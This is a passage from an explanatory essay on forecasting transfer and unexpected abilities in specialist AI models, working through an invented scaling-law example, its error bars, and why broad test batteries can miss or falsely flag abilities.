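Suppose a developer planning a specialist model trains three pilot models on its source data, with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the same small target dataset, their effective target data is 1.0, 2.4 and 5.8 million characters, respectively. (All the numbers are invented.) Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the amount by 2.4, so the exponent is $\log_{10} 2.4$, or 0.38. As a first check, the developer can predict the largest pilot's result from the other two, which gives 5.8 million. The forecast for 10 billion parameters is $10^{3 \times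 0.38}$ million characters, or about 13.8 million.

The exponent could easily be wrong. With three evenly spaced sizes, the slope of a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes depends only on the smallest and largest models. If the first measurement were too high by a factor of 1.26 and the last too low by the same factor, the exponent would be off by 0.1. Errors of that size are plausible, since the text-to-Python law was off by about a factor of two on an example from the paper that introduced it.

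An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the forecast by a factor of 1.26 at 10 times the size of the largest pilot, and by a factor of $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6, at 100 times its size, which is 100 billion parameters. The central forecast for 100 billion parameters is 33 million characters, with a range from 21 to 53 million.

To convert this into a loss, the developer needs to know how a 100-billion-parameter model would do when trained from scratch on various amounts of target data, which requires a second extrapolation. Suppose, generously, that the developer knows the curve exactly:

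$$L = 1 + \left(\frac{D}{33\text{ million}}\right)^{-0.28}$$

Suppose also that the test score is $1/(1 + e^{(L-2)/w})$, where a smaller $w$ makes the score rise more steeply as the loss falls.

| True exponent | Effective data | Loss | Score on a steep test ($w = 0.05$) | Score on a gradual test ($w = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 21 million | 2.14 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.38 | 33 million | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
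| 0.48 | 53 million | 1.88 | 92% | 65% |

The forecast of loss is fairly good, to within 7 percent, but on the steep test the specialist could still fail nearly every question or answer nearly all of them correctly. The developer also has to estimate the loss at which the score rises. If the midpoint is 1.9 instead of 2.0, the score on the steep test falls from 50 to 12 percent even when the forecast of loss is perfect. Snell and colleagues would count an estimate with that error as a success. A real threshold between the pilots and the planned model would add an error that the table leaves out.

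For a safety evaluation, it would be better to extrapolate the pilot models' loss on the target domain, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues did. This avoids a second extrapolation and measures spillover directly, because the pilot models have not yet trained on any target data.

### Domains that nobody tests

A developer could look for unexpected abilities by giving the pilot models a broad set of tests and extrapolating each result. Measuring loss would take less work, because it requires only sample text from each domain instead of a set of questions. It could also reveal progress earlier. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the loss on ARC-Challenge followed a regular curve even for a Mamba model whose accuracy never rose above chance.

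A large battery of tests would produce false alarms. If a developer tested 1,000 domains where nothing transfers, and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 50 would appear to show transfer. The developer also couldn't tell from a lower loss which ability had produced it, since better pattern detection alone could improve results across the whole battery.

The battery could also miss real abilities. It can't include domains that nobody has thought of, a genome model can't take a test written in English, and some abilities might appear only after a little fine-tuning. The method of Snell and colleagues could help with the last problem, but fine-tuning five snapshots on six amounts of data in each of 1,000 domains would take 30,000 runs. Snell and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning on one task may be less effective for abilities that combine many skills, such as those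 of agents.

Patterns among the tested domains might help predict performance in untested ones. A few factors underlie general models' benchmark scores, so a small set of tests might predict many other scores, but these factors may not apply to a specialist model. Longpre and colleagues came closer to what a forecaster needs with a statistical model that estimates transfer between unmeasured pairs of languages. But it covered only human languages, and it did not use smaller models' results to predict those of larger ones.

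None of the forecasts described here identified an unexpected ability before training. The APPS forecast comes closest, because it concerned an ability that no model in the family had yet shown. But the researchers chose the task, and programming was an obvious ability to test. Even Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, which were months ahead of the trend, were in a domain evaluators already tracked.

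A developer could at least estimate how often such surprises occur. Before training, forecasters would publish a predicted range of losses for every domain in their battery, including those where they expect no transfer, along with a general rule for predicting transfer to any domain. A separate group would draw 100 more domains at random from a long list, such as a library's subject catalogue, keep them secret, and apply the rule to them after training. If all 100 fell within their predicted ranges, the share of surprises on the whole list would probably be below 3 percent, which could still mean up to 30 surprises in a catalogue of 1,000 subjects.
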